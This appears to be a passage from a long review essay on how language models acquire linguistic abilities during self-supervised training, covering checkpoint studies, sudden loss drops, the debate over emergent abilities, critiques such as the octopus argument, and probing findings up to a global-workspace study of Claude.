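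The smaller model was therefore taught to translate, although its developers had not set out to supply examples. Its training text contained millions of them, and much of the ability disappeared without them. Van Duijn and colleagues argue, in part, that base models learn without labels, but for an ability like translation, somebody has to check the training text for examples before accepting that claim.

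The evidence that models learn without being taught is stronger for word classes. Elman's artificial sentences contained no grammar lessons, and the speech to children that Huebner and Willits used must have contained very few, yet both networks separated nouns from verbs. A tagged sentence helps a model answer "Is 'watch' a noun here?", which requires the word "noun". To predict the next word, however, a model only needs to treat "watch" as it treats other nouns. Labels hidden in the training data are therefore a bigger concern when researchers test grammar by asking a model questions than when they examine its vectors or its word predictions.

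## When do these abilities appear during training, and do they appear suddenly?

To find out when a model acquired an ability, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They give each checkpoint the same test and look for the point at which the score rises. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, so this research depends on a few open projects, mainly Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

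### Steps and tokens

Pythia is a family of base models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each has 154 public checkpoints from a training run of 143,000 steps on 300 billion tokens. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, and in Pythia it uses about 2.1 million tokens. The first checkpoints are close together (after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and so on), but later ones are 1,000 steps apart. Researchers can therefore date early changes quite precisely, but later ones only to within about 2 billion tokens.

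Training steps in different projects aren't comparable, because they cover different amounts of text. In one of the BERT experiments below, a step used 131,072 tokens, so 20,000 of those steps cover as much text as 1,250 of Pythia's.

### Word forms and word meaning

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, by Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), measures when models learn morphology, the forms that words take. The researchers wrote roughly 30 sentence pairs, such as "I love books" and "I love book", and computed the probability of each ending at successive training checkpoints. In Pythia, the correct forms began to gain probability by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, when they were roughly 30 times as probable as the wrong ones.

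According to the paper, word meaning settles only after 100 billion tokens. The researchers measured this by comparing each word's vector during training with its vector at the end. This method shows when the vector stops changing, which may be long after the model has learned most of the word's meaning.

A more direct measure gives an earlier date. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, studied embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the model adds any context. They computed the distances between the embeddings of many words and correlated them with two other measures. For meaning, they used people's ratings of how similar two words are. For word classes, they used a distance of 0 if two words shared a class and 1 if they didn't.

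In the largest Pythia model, the correlation with human ratings came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. The correlation with word classes peaked at around 15% of training, or 45 billion tokens, and then fell a little. In OLMo, the correlation with word classes began to rise more slowly at a similar point but kept rising, and Papadimitriou and Prince don't know why.

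They also found that embeddings keep moving long after these correlations level off. The words that moved closest together late in training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The two papers probably give such different dates for meaning because the broad pattern of similarities forms early, while individual vectors keep shifting. The claim that morphology comes before meaning is secure only if "meaning" refers to the final state of the vectors. If it refers to agreement with human judgements of similarity, morphology and meaning could develop at about the same time.

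Word frequency makes it hard to rank words or word classes by how early a model learns them. Embeddings of common words settled first, and only the 100 most common lost all trace of their random starting values. Function words such as "the" settled before words such as "cat", but they are also far more common, and Papadimitriou and Prince couldn't tell whether word class or frequency explained the difference.

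### Learning from sound

Unlike text models, which receive written words, models that learn from recordings have to find words in a continuous signal. Self-supervised speech models learn to do this without transcripts, by predicting hidden stretches of sound from the rest of the recording. Researchers can therefore examine these models during training to see whether they learn phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, before grammar.

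In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) adapted the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning had used to find sentence trees in BERT. For phonemes, they looked for directions in which the distance between two vowels' vectors matched how differently people form those vowels in the mouth. For word meaning, the distance between two nouns' vectors had to match the number of links between the nouns in WordNet, a database that places "cat" below "animal".

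In wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on English, phonemes came first, followed by some word meaning and finally syntax. The phoneme score had developed by about 90,000 steps, after roughly a billion words, counting repetitions. (A child hears about 10 million in the first year.)

The middle stage is doubtful. The speech model's score for word meaning peaked at a correlation of only 0.1, compared with 0.29 for a Pythia model, and models trained on music or environmental sounds did about as well as the speech model. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are neighbours in WordNet and also sound alike, so a model could score above zero without learning any meanings. Orhan and colleagues consider it unresolved whether word meaning or syntax comes first.

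In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026), de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and tested them for nine kinds of structure. They compared these with a model trained on sounds other than speech. In the wav2vec model whose curves they plot in detail, scores for basic acoustics rose sharply in the first 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. Most linguistic scores overtook those of the comparison model at around the same point, but word classes did so only at about 25,000 steps and grammatical links between words at about 50,000.

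Most of the scores began to rise at the very start of training, so these dates don't mark separate, consecutive stages. The order was mostly the same in two training runs of each design, but it depended on what the models had to predict. One design, HuBERT, first learned to predict categories based on acoustics. In a second round of training, it predicted categories based on the first-round model's inner vectors, and the different kinds of structure developed much more in parallel.

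Syntax therefore came last in both speech studies. Word classes also came late in the Dutch models, but they appear early in text models' embeddings. The tests differ, though, because an embedding can reflect, without any context, that "table" is usually a noun, while a speech model has to recognise the word first. De Heer Kloots and colleagues add that syntax may come late simply because it depends on longer stretches of sound.

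None of these four studies measured when coreference appears during training. The morphology study includes pronoun pairs such as "he visits her" and "he visits she", but these test the pronoun's form, not whom it refers to. In a trained BERT, Tenney and colleagues found coreference in higher layers than word classes. This doesn't show that coreference forms later in training, because the order of layers needn't match the order of learning. In the second-round HuBERT models, for example, phonemes were clearest in higher layers than word meaning and syntax, yet phoneme scores were among the first to reach their maximum.

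### A sudden drop in BERT's loss

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained the 12-layer BERT three times from different random starting values. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or after 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. Two other measures changed around the same time:

- *Syntactic attention* is the specialisation of certain heads in grammatical relations, which the researchers measured with Clark and colleagues' method.
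- *Grammatical ability* is accuracy on the sentence pairs in BLiMP.

Syntactic attention rose first, almost entirely within a short window, and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb. To date each change, the researchers looked for the sharpest upward bend in the curve:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \big\{[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]\big\},$$

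where $f(t)$ is the score at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps. If a score goes from 52 to 53 to 65 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value at the middle one is 12 minus 1, or 11. Every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, including a smooth one, so the formula dates a change but doesn't prove that it is sudden. The better evidence for suddenness is that syntactic attention shot up at a similar point in all three runs.

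### Was the attention needed?

One change coming before another doesn't show that it caused it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained further BERTs with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical links, so these models, unlike an ordinary BERT, did get some grammatical information from outside the text. The results after 100,000 steps were:

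| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

(The paper gives the amount of training as about 13 million tokens, but its batch size implies 13 billion.)

When the researchers penalised syntactic attention throughout training, the sudden rise in grammatical ability disappeared and the final score was lower. They conclude that this attention is necessary for BERT's grammatical abilities. That is too strong for BLiMP as a whole, because the penalised model kept about 70% of the normal model's lead over chance (0.5). They also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may also have done more general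 damage, because the meaning of a word's grammatical partners helps to predict it, as "repaired" helps to predict "watch".

Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than removing a head from a finished model, because a finished model may depend on that head in ways that have little to do with grammar. In this experiment, BERT could develop a substitute throughout training, but it developed only a partial one.

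Rewarding syntactic attention didn't help with grammar and greatly increased the loss. Penalising it for a short time lowered the loss slightly, but this advantage faded with longer training. The researchers suggest that syntactic attention competes with another strategy that depends less on which words are close by. When they suppressed syntactic attention, this other strategy appeared at about 6,000 steps. The timing of an ability can also affect whether a model acquires it at all. When the researchers kept the penalty on well past 6,000 steps, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened, even after they removed the penalty.

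### Following a feature with a crosscoder

A rise in accuracy doesn't reveal what changed inside the model. Comparing the vectors of two checkpoints directly is difficult too, because the same information may lie along different directions in each. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut used a crosscoder, a small network that describes several checkpoints with one shared list of features. They chose checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, then proceeded as follows:

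1. They ran the same text through all three checkpoints and saved the vectors from the middle layer.
2. They trained the crosscoder to turn the three vectors at each token into a single list of 16,384 numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the strength of one feature.
3. From that list, the crosscoder had to rebuild all three original vectors.
4. The researchers estimated how switching off each feature would affect the answers of each checkpoint.

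If $x_c$ is the vector from checkpoint $c$, the list of features $f$ and the rebuilt vectors $\hat{x}_c$ are

$$f = \max\Big(0, \sum_c W_c x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = V_c f + d_c.$$

Training adjusts $W_c$, $V_c$, $b$ and $d_c$ to make the rebuilt vectors accurate, with a penalty for using many features at once. Each checkpoint has its own $V_c$, so a feature can be strong in one checkpoint and absent from another while keeping the same place in the list.

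The fourth step used sentences that test agreement between subject and verb. Suppose that the text so far is "The students", and that "are" is right and "is" is wrong. The researchers computed

$$m = \log p(\text{is}) - \log p(\text{are}),$$

which increases as the model moves towards the wrong answer. The effect $E_c$ of a feature in checkpoint $c$ is the change in $m$ when the feature goes to zero. Their measure, RelIE, gives each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

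$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{k} |E_k|}.$$

One feature responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". The shares of its total effect across the three checkpoints were 0.02 after 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion, so it began to matter for agreement between 1 and 4 billion tokens. A feature for the single noun "woman" had its largest share, 0.55, at the first checkpoint. A feature for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", also had its largest share then.

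Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models start with detectors for particular words or fragments and later develop more general grammatical ones. The examples fit this, but the researchers described only the features with the largest effects, and did so by hand. RelIE, which they used to date the features, gives shares, not amounts, so a feature with a tiny effect at every checkpoint can still have a share of 0.9 at one of them. It also doesn't show whether a feature helped or harmed the answer. The researchers estimated the effects from the model's gradients, and such estimates usually, but not always, agree well with the results of switching a feature off.

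The model's accuracy on agreement rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The model seems to have learned simpler cases, such as irregular plurals, before sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb. After 4 billion tokens accuracy hardly changed, but new features kept appearing, including one for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance". The way a model produces its answers can thus keep changing while its accuracy stays level.

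### Encoded before it is expressed

A model may also encode an answer before it can output it. To predict a word, the model takes the dot product of the last layer's vector $h$ with an output vector $w$ for each word in the vocabulary, and the word with the largest $h \cdot w$ gets the highest probability. The output vectors start out random too, so a model can fail a test because they haven't been trained enough.

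*Learning to Read Out*, by He, Shen and colleagues (2026), describes a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters that, after 1,000 training steps, gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers combined the same vector $h$ with the output vectors from the end of training, "are" became more probable. The information about the plural was already in $h$, but the early output vectors did not pick it up.

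The researchers used probes to confirm that two Pythia models encoded whether the subject was singular or plural before their predictions reflected it. The researchers also trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast training changed their output vectors. Changing these vectors faster closed the gap between encoding and prediction sooner and hardly affected the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the result makes sense.

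In Pythia, the output vectors changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Converting the dates for Pythia to tokens shows how this compares with the other findings:

| Change in Pythia models | Tokens (billions) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word forms begin to gain probability | by about 0.1 | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| Agreement accuracy goes from chance to over 90% | 0.13 to 4 | Bayazit and colleagues |
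| Output vectors reorganise | 1.2 to 3.3 | He and colleagues |
| Correct word forms level off | 1 to 10 | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| Embeddings match human similarity ratings about as well as they ever will | by about 21 | Papadimitriou and Prince |
| Embeddings match word classes best | about 45 | Papadimitriou and Prince |

The output vectors reorganise while agreement accuracy jumps, so part of the jump may come from the model learning to express what it already encodes. This would also affect when any other ability measured through predictions, including coreference, seems to appear.

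The choice of axis can also make a change look more sudden. Graphs of training often use a logarithmic scale for tokens, so 0.1, 1 and 10 billion are evenly spaced. Suppose a score rises fastest at the start and then slows steadily, covering 10% of its total rise by 0.1 billion tokens, 63% by 1 billion and nearly all by 10 billion. On a logarithmic scale, this curve looks flat, then steep, then flat again, even though the rise never sped up.

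### Jumps with model size

The best-known claims about sudden abilities compare finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, uses "emergent" in its other, disputed sense. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that no one could predict it from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on some arithmetic problems, while those at or above that size did much better.

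Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If an answer has $n$ words and the model gets each right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^n$. For ten words:

| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right | Loss per word |
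|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.05 |

From 0.5 to 0.8, the model improves a great deal, but its all-or-nothing score stays low. From 0.8 to 0.95, a smaller improvement raises that score from 11% to 60%. On a graph of exact answers, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the loss per word falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests involved all-or-nothing measures. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement became smooth.

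I find this convincing for many of the reported jumps. But it doesn't make all-or-nothing scores wrong, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and someone who needs the answer will notice the jump. It also doesn't explain every sudden change. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous measures instead of accuracy and still found abrupt changes, and the drop in BERT's loss doesn't depend on a threshold. But Chen and colleagues' result concerns changes during training, so it doesn't support Wei's claim about model size.

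The linguistic abilities that researchers have compared across model sizes show little sign of a jump. In Orhan and colleagues' tests of text models, the score for noun meanings rose steadily with size in the Pythia family, and the score for sentence structure rose and then levelled off. But these scores are averages over many words and sentences, which can hide jumps in particular constructions. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues found such hidden transitions during training by sorting examples by how their losses changed.

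### Differences between runs

Many comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size because large runs are expensive. But two runs with the same design and text can turn out differently, since they start from different random values and may process the text in a different order.

In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues proposed that this variation could itself produce apparent jumps. Suppose a run scores 90% if it learns a task and 10% if it doesn't. If the chance of learning it is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one, the average scores over many runs rise smoothly, from 26% to 50% to 74%. But a researcher with only one run of each size could see a jump from 10% to 90%, at a size that depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found such two-peaked distributions of scores in small models trained on artificial tasks, where some series of runs showed a sudden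 jump with size and others a smooth rise.

Runs seem to be more alike in ordinary language learning. The PolyPythias project (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, with nine new random starts for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Its developers found that training generally followed a very consistent course, with a few outliers. The Dutch speech models were also fairly consistent from run to run, as was the timing of the changes in Chen and colleagues' three BERTs. But when Chen and colleagues compared finished BERTs from different random starts, those with more syntactic attention weren't better at grammar.

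Results on single examples vary more. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested five small GPT-2 models that differed only in their random start, and three failed an example about verb forms that the other two passed. In Pythia, the models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters preferred "smiles indicate happiness" to "smiles indicate happy", but the 6.9-billion model didn't. The paper explains this as a dip that larger models recover from, but it tested only one sentence and one run of each size, so the dip could just as easily be chance.

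## Can the training objective tell us what else a model has learned?

Van Duijn and colleagues needed only a couple of sentences for the argument behind "by-catch". With the unstated premises added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The training objective scores a model's word predictions and nothing else.
2. Many different internal arrangements can produce good predictions.
3. People wrote the training text, and many of their abilities left traces in it.
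4. Trained models have at least two abilities that nobody taught them, namely distinguishing word classes and resolving coreference.
5. The objective alone therefore can't tell us whether a model has some further ability or lacks it.

### How well the premises hold up

The training objective scores only predictions, at least for base models, but other things also shape a model. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows a scheme from the psychologist John Anderson, who described a system by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a base model like GPT-3, these are next-word prediction, text from the internet and the transformer architecture. We can work out more about the model from all three than from the objective alone.

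The claim that many internal arrangements predict well also has support. Chen and colleagues' BERTs from different random starts differed in how much syntactic attention they had, and those with more of it weren't better at grammar. But "many" doesn't mean "any", and the loss formula shows how much freedom is left. If $q$ is the model and $p$ describes how words really follow contexts, the average loss splits into two parts:

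$$L(q) = H + \sum_c p(c)\, D_c(q).$$

Here $H$ is the loss of the best possible predictor, $p(c)$ is how often context $c$ occurs, and $D_c(q)$ is the model's extra loss in that context (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's). Suppose a model's loss is 0.05 bits per word above the minimum, and some ability matters at one word in 1,000, where lacking it adds one bit of loss. Lacking the ability then adds only 0.001 bits per word on average, a fiftieth of the excess. Two models could have the same loss even if only one has the ability.

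Word classes, by contrast, affect the prediction of almost every word. A model that couldn't distinguish them would have a noticeably high loss, so a low loss is good evidence that a model has learned something like them. The loss is much more informative about abilities that often affect prediction than about those that rarely do.

The premise about traces in the text is the easiest to overrate. A web page may print a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. A model that could factor the number would predict the page better, but no known factoring method is fast enough, so training can't produce the ability. A model can also learn to predict text without the ability that produced it. For example, it can learn that "sour" often follows "lemons are" without having a sense of taste.

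Word classes and coreference show that models can acquire abilities they weren't taught, but they are favourable cases. Every sentence has word classes, pronouns are among the most common words in English, and tracking coreference helps a model predict them. Another ability might improve only one prediction in a million, or a simpler method might work nearly as well. Researchers also chose which abilities to study, so we can't use these two successes to estimate what share of human abilities a model acquires.

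The conclusion does follow, as long as it is limited to what the training objective alone can tell us. That is enough reason to look for an ability. To expect to find it, we would also have to show that it improves predictions often enough to matter, that a network can learn it from text, and that no simpler method would work as well.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Several critics think that examining a model's internals is irrelevant, because predicting words could never amount to more than predicting words. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that people misdescribe what they are asking when they prompt a model. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, illustrates Shanahan's view with the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is". On Shanahan's account, the person is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistical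 patterns in the training text. The answer "Amsterdam" therefore does not show that the model knows any geography or understands the question as a person would. Shanahan objects largely to the use of words such as "know" and "believe", which people normally apply to one another in a shared world where they can check and correct a belief.

In a different argument from 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded that a system which receives only form has no way of learning meaning. They define meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. They illustrate the argument with a story in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering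 one of the speakers in place of the other. Its small talk is convincing, but when the speaker asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has no useful advice to give, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller's argument applies to abilities that require contact with the things words stand for, so it doesn't count against a model learning word classes or coreference from text. They don't deny that form can be learned from form, and coreference, as annotators mark it, is a relation between expressions in a text. The octopus could learn to connect "she" with "Mary" without any idea that Mary is a woman on an island.

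The reply in van Dijk's thesis first appeared in 2023 as a paper with three co-authors, and all four also worked on the by-catch paper. They accept that the objective is simple, but argue that critics overlook how a model represents its input. In the example, a model may have encoded that "of the Netherlands" belongs with "the capital city", and its vectors for "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam" may be related in a way that helps it find the answer. This is an illustration, and they don't claim that any particular model works this way. They also say their argument doesn't require models to "really" understand anything. They warn that dismissing models as mere predictors could discourage people from studying how models work. Instead, they propose asking when it helps people to describe a model as understanding something, for instance because the description lets them anticipate what it will do.

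The two sides are partly addressing different questions. It is true that a base model only outputs word predictions, just as a chess program only outputs moves. Whether "it only predicts words" also describes what happens inside the model is an empirical question, and the evidence on word classes and binding counts against the simpler versions of that claim. Shanahan's point still holds, because no amount of internal structure settles whether "know" is the right word. The reply's claim that a model's representations are not reducible to its training data or objective is slightly too strong. Data, objective and architecture did produce them, although nobody can deduce them from the objective alone.

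### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024) instead distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the use of language together with other capacities such as logical reasoning, tracking a situation or working out what someone intends. They argue that language models are good at the first and much less reliable at the second. They separate the two mainly because language and thought rely on different circuits in the human brain. Some people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still compose music and solve logic puzzles.

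On this view, the by-catch of word prediction should consist mostly of grammar, but grammar alone is not always enough to resolve coreference. It determines who got hurt in "Mary's sister hurt herself", while the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase also requires knowledge of the world. Coreference, one of the two standard examples of by-catch, therefore includes some functional competence, though it is also the less reliable of the two.

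Van Dijk and his co-authors find the distinction useful but doubt that anyone can test it on a language model in the usual way. A person with aphasia can show thought without words, for example by composing music, whereas a text model receives every problem and gives every answer in words. Its failure could be due to the wording, and if it succeeds, it may have exploited a link between words in the question and words in the answer. They also object to pass-or-fail tests, because people's abilities come in degrees, and someone who excels at logic may be a terrible composer.

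These objections make the distinction hard to test from the outside, but they don't refute it. A researcher who can interfere with a model's internal states can instead disable part of the processing and see which tasks the model does worse on.

### What the objective does predict

McCoy and colleagues think people have made too little use of the training objective. They compare language models with birds. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Someone who knew only what each bird has to do to survive could have predicted this. Language models have to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even where probability should be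 irrelevant.

Their main example is a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, called "rot-13", "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". People on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 2 is no harder to decode, but it appears about 60 times less often online. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did much better on rot-13 than on the shift of 2.

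To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news site, then replaced some of the words with less likely ones of the same length, and finally shuffled the words of the altered sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The rule for decoding is the same for all three. These are some of GPT-4's results:

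| Task | Easier condition | % right | Harder condition | % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | likely answer | 51 | unlikely answer | 13 |
| Reverse the order of words | likely answer | 97 | unlikely answer | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | common version | 42 | rare version | 23 |
| Encode in rot-13 | likely input | 21 | unlikely input | 11 |

Bayes' rule explains why the answer's probability matters:

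$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto p(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\; p(\text{answer}).$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor makes no difference. But suppose a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, so that the first factor is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, and the wrong answer is 20 times as probable in English. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong answer gets a probability of 69%. GPT-4's mistakes often look like this. When it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

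McCoy and colleagues also checked that the models could spell, since a model that receives tokens might not have access to letters. Both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 words correctly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both instruction-tuned, and the researchers left the effects of instruction tuning for later work. They reasoned that next-word prediction makes up much more of the training and so probably matters more. That is plausible, but comparing the two models with their base versions would have been a better test.

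A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the study with an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with rewards to work through problems step by step before answering. The model did far better than the earlier models on rare tasks, and it scored similarly on the rare and common versions in the original tests. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

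Some of the remaining effects appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder or measured more than accuracy. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly (99.9%, against 100% for first letters), but used far more hidden reasoning tokens than it did for first letters. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so these figures don't show how large the effect is today.

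The training objective therefore made it possible to predict something that people would not have guessed from the tasks themselves. This limits the scope of the by-catch argument but doesn't refute it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. Their method predicts where an ability will be weak if a model has it. This fits the pronoun tests by Gautam and colleagues, in which models did best with "he" and worst with the rarer singular "they" and "xe".

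### What turned up when researchers looked

The first well-known surprise came in 2017, when Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a probe on labelled reviews to tell praise from criticism, and it relied heavily on a single unit. A threshold on that unit's value classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a probe on all the units. Holding the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote text made the reviews positive or negative, which showed that the network also used the information.

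The network's training was purely self-supervised, and only the probe used labels. The finding makes sense in hindsight, because a review that starts with praise usually continues that way.

Emily Reif and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT separates the senses of a word. The noun "watch" can mean a timepiece or a period of guard duty, so knowing its word class isn't enough to identify the sense. The researchers averaged BERT's vectors for each sense over labelled examples, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 on a standard test, against 64.8 for always choosing a word's most common sense. BERT itself had received only self-supervised training. The result shows that the vectors contain information about senses, but not that BERT's predictions depend on it.

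Gabriel Grand and colleagues (2022) looked for knowledge about objects in word vectors. They drew a line through the vector space from words like "small" to words like "large", and recorded where animal names such as "mouse" and "elephant" fell along it. They then compared these positions with people's ratings of the animals' size. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as the danger of animals or the cost of clothing, and the order matched human ratings significantly in more than half.

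Van Duijn and colleagues cite this study, along with Reif's, as evidence of emergent abilities in language models. But the study's vectors came from GloVe, which learns from counts of how often words occur near each other. The training used no labels, so it was self-supervised in the broad sense, but GloVe isn't a transformer and doesn't predict words in context. The result shows how much information about the world simple word statistics contain, but not whether a model can use it.

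The clearest case is a small GPT-style network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained from scratch on records of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over the discs they have trapped. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves written as names of squares, without being given the rules or any description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it almost never predicted an illegal move.

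A probe with a hidden layer could identify whether each square was empty, black or white, and was wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the internal vectors so that the probe's output would show a different disc on one square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that could never occur in a real game.

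The network's training was entirely self-supervised, and the evidence shows that it not only represents the board but uses that representation. The result is also relevant to Bender and Koller's octopus story, because the network received only form and still learned to represent the arrangement of discs that had produced it. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the board is part of the pattern of moves, and that the network doesn't understand what a disc is. The game also suits the argument for learning by prediction unusually well, because the position of the discs determines which moves are legal. Almost every prediction therefore benefits from tracking the discs, much as almost every prediction in Parley's artificial language benefits from parsing.

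### A workspace inside Claude

A more recent finding is harder to predict from the training objective. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these systems can draw on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

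A model's predictions come from comparing its final vector with each word's output vector $w$. To apply the same idea to a middle layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change to a vector there affects the final vectors at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

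The score of a word at layer $\ell$ is then roughly $w \cdot J_\ell h_\ell$. A high score means that vectors like $h_\ell$ tend to make the model produce that word at some point. Because of the averaging, the model may not be about to output it.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the model's middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of each vector that stood for "spider" with the corresponding part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

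In one test of word classes, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, it answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" was not among the high-scoring words at any position. When asked which part of speech came next, it answered correctly, and "adjective" was among the high-scoring words at three positions. The model therefore used the word class in both cases, but the label entered the workspace only when the model had to name it.

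The researchers also removed the ten strongest workspace directions at every position and tested the model on a range of tasks. In the heaviest version, accuracy on problems like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. The model still wrote fluently, and its judgements of whether sentences were grammatical hardly changed. This resembles the distinction between formal and functional competence, though the evidence comes from interfering with the model instead of comparing test scores. The match is loose, because the model could also still answer multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish instead between flexible and automatic processing.

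All these experiments used instruction-tuned models, so by themselves they can't show that word prediction produced the workspace. The researchers also compared one such model with its base model and report that the base model already had the workspace. They conclude that next-word prediction is enough to create it, and that later training adds the assistant's point of view. They don't know when it forms during training or whether small models have one.

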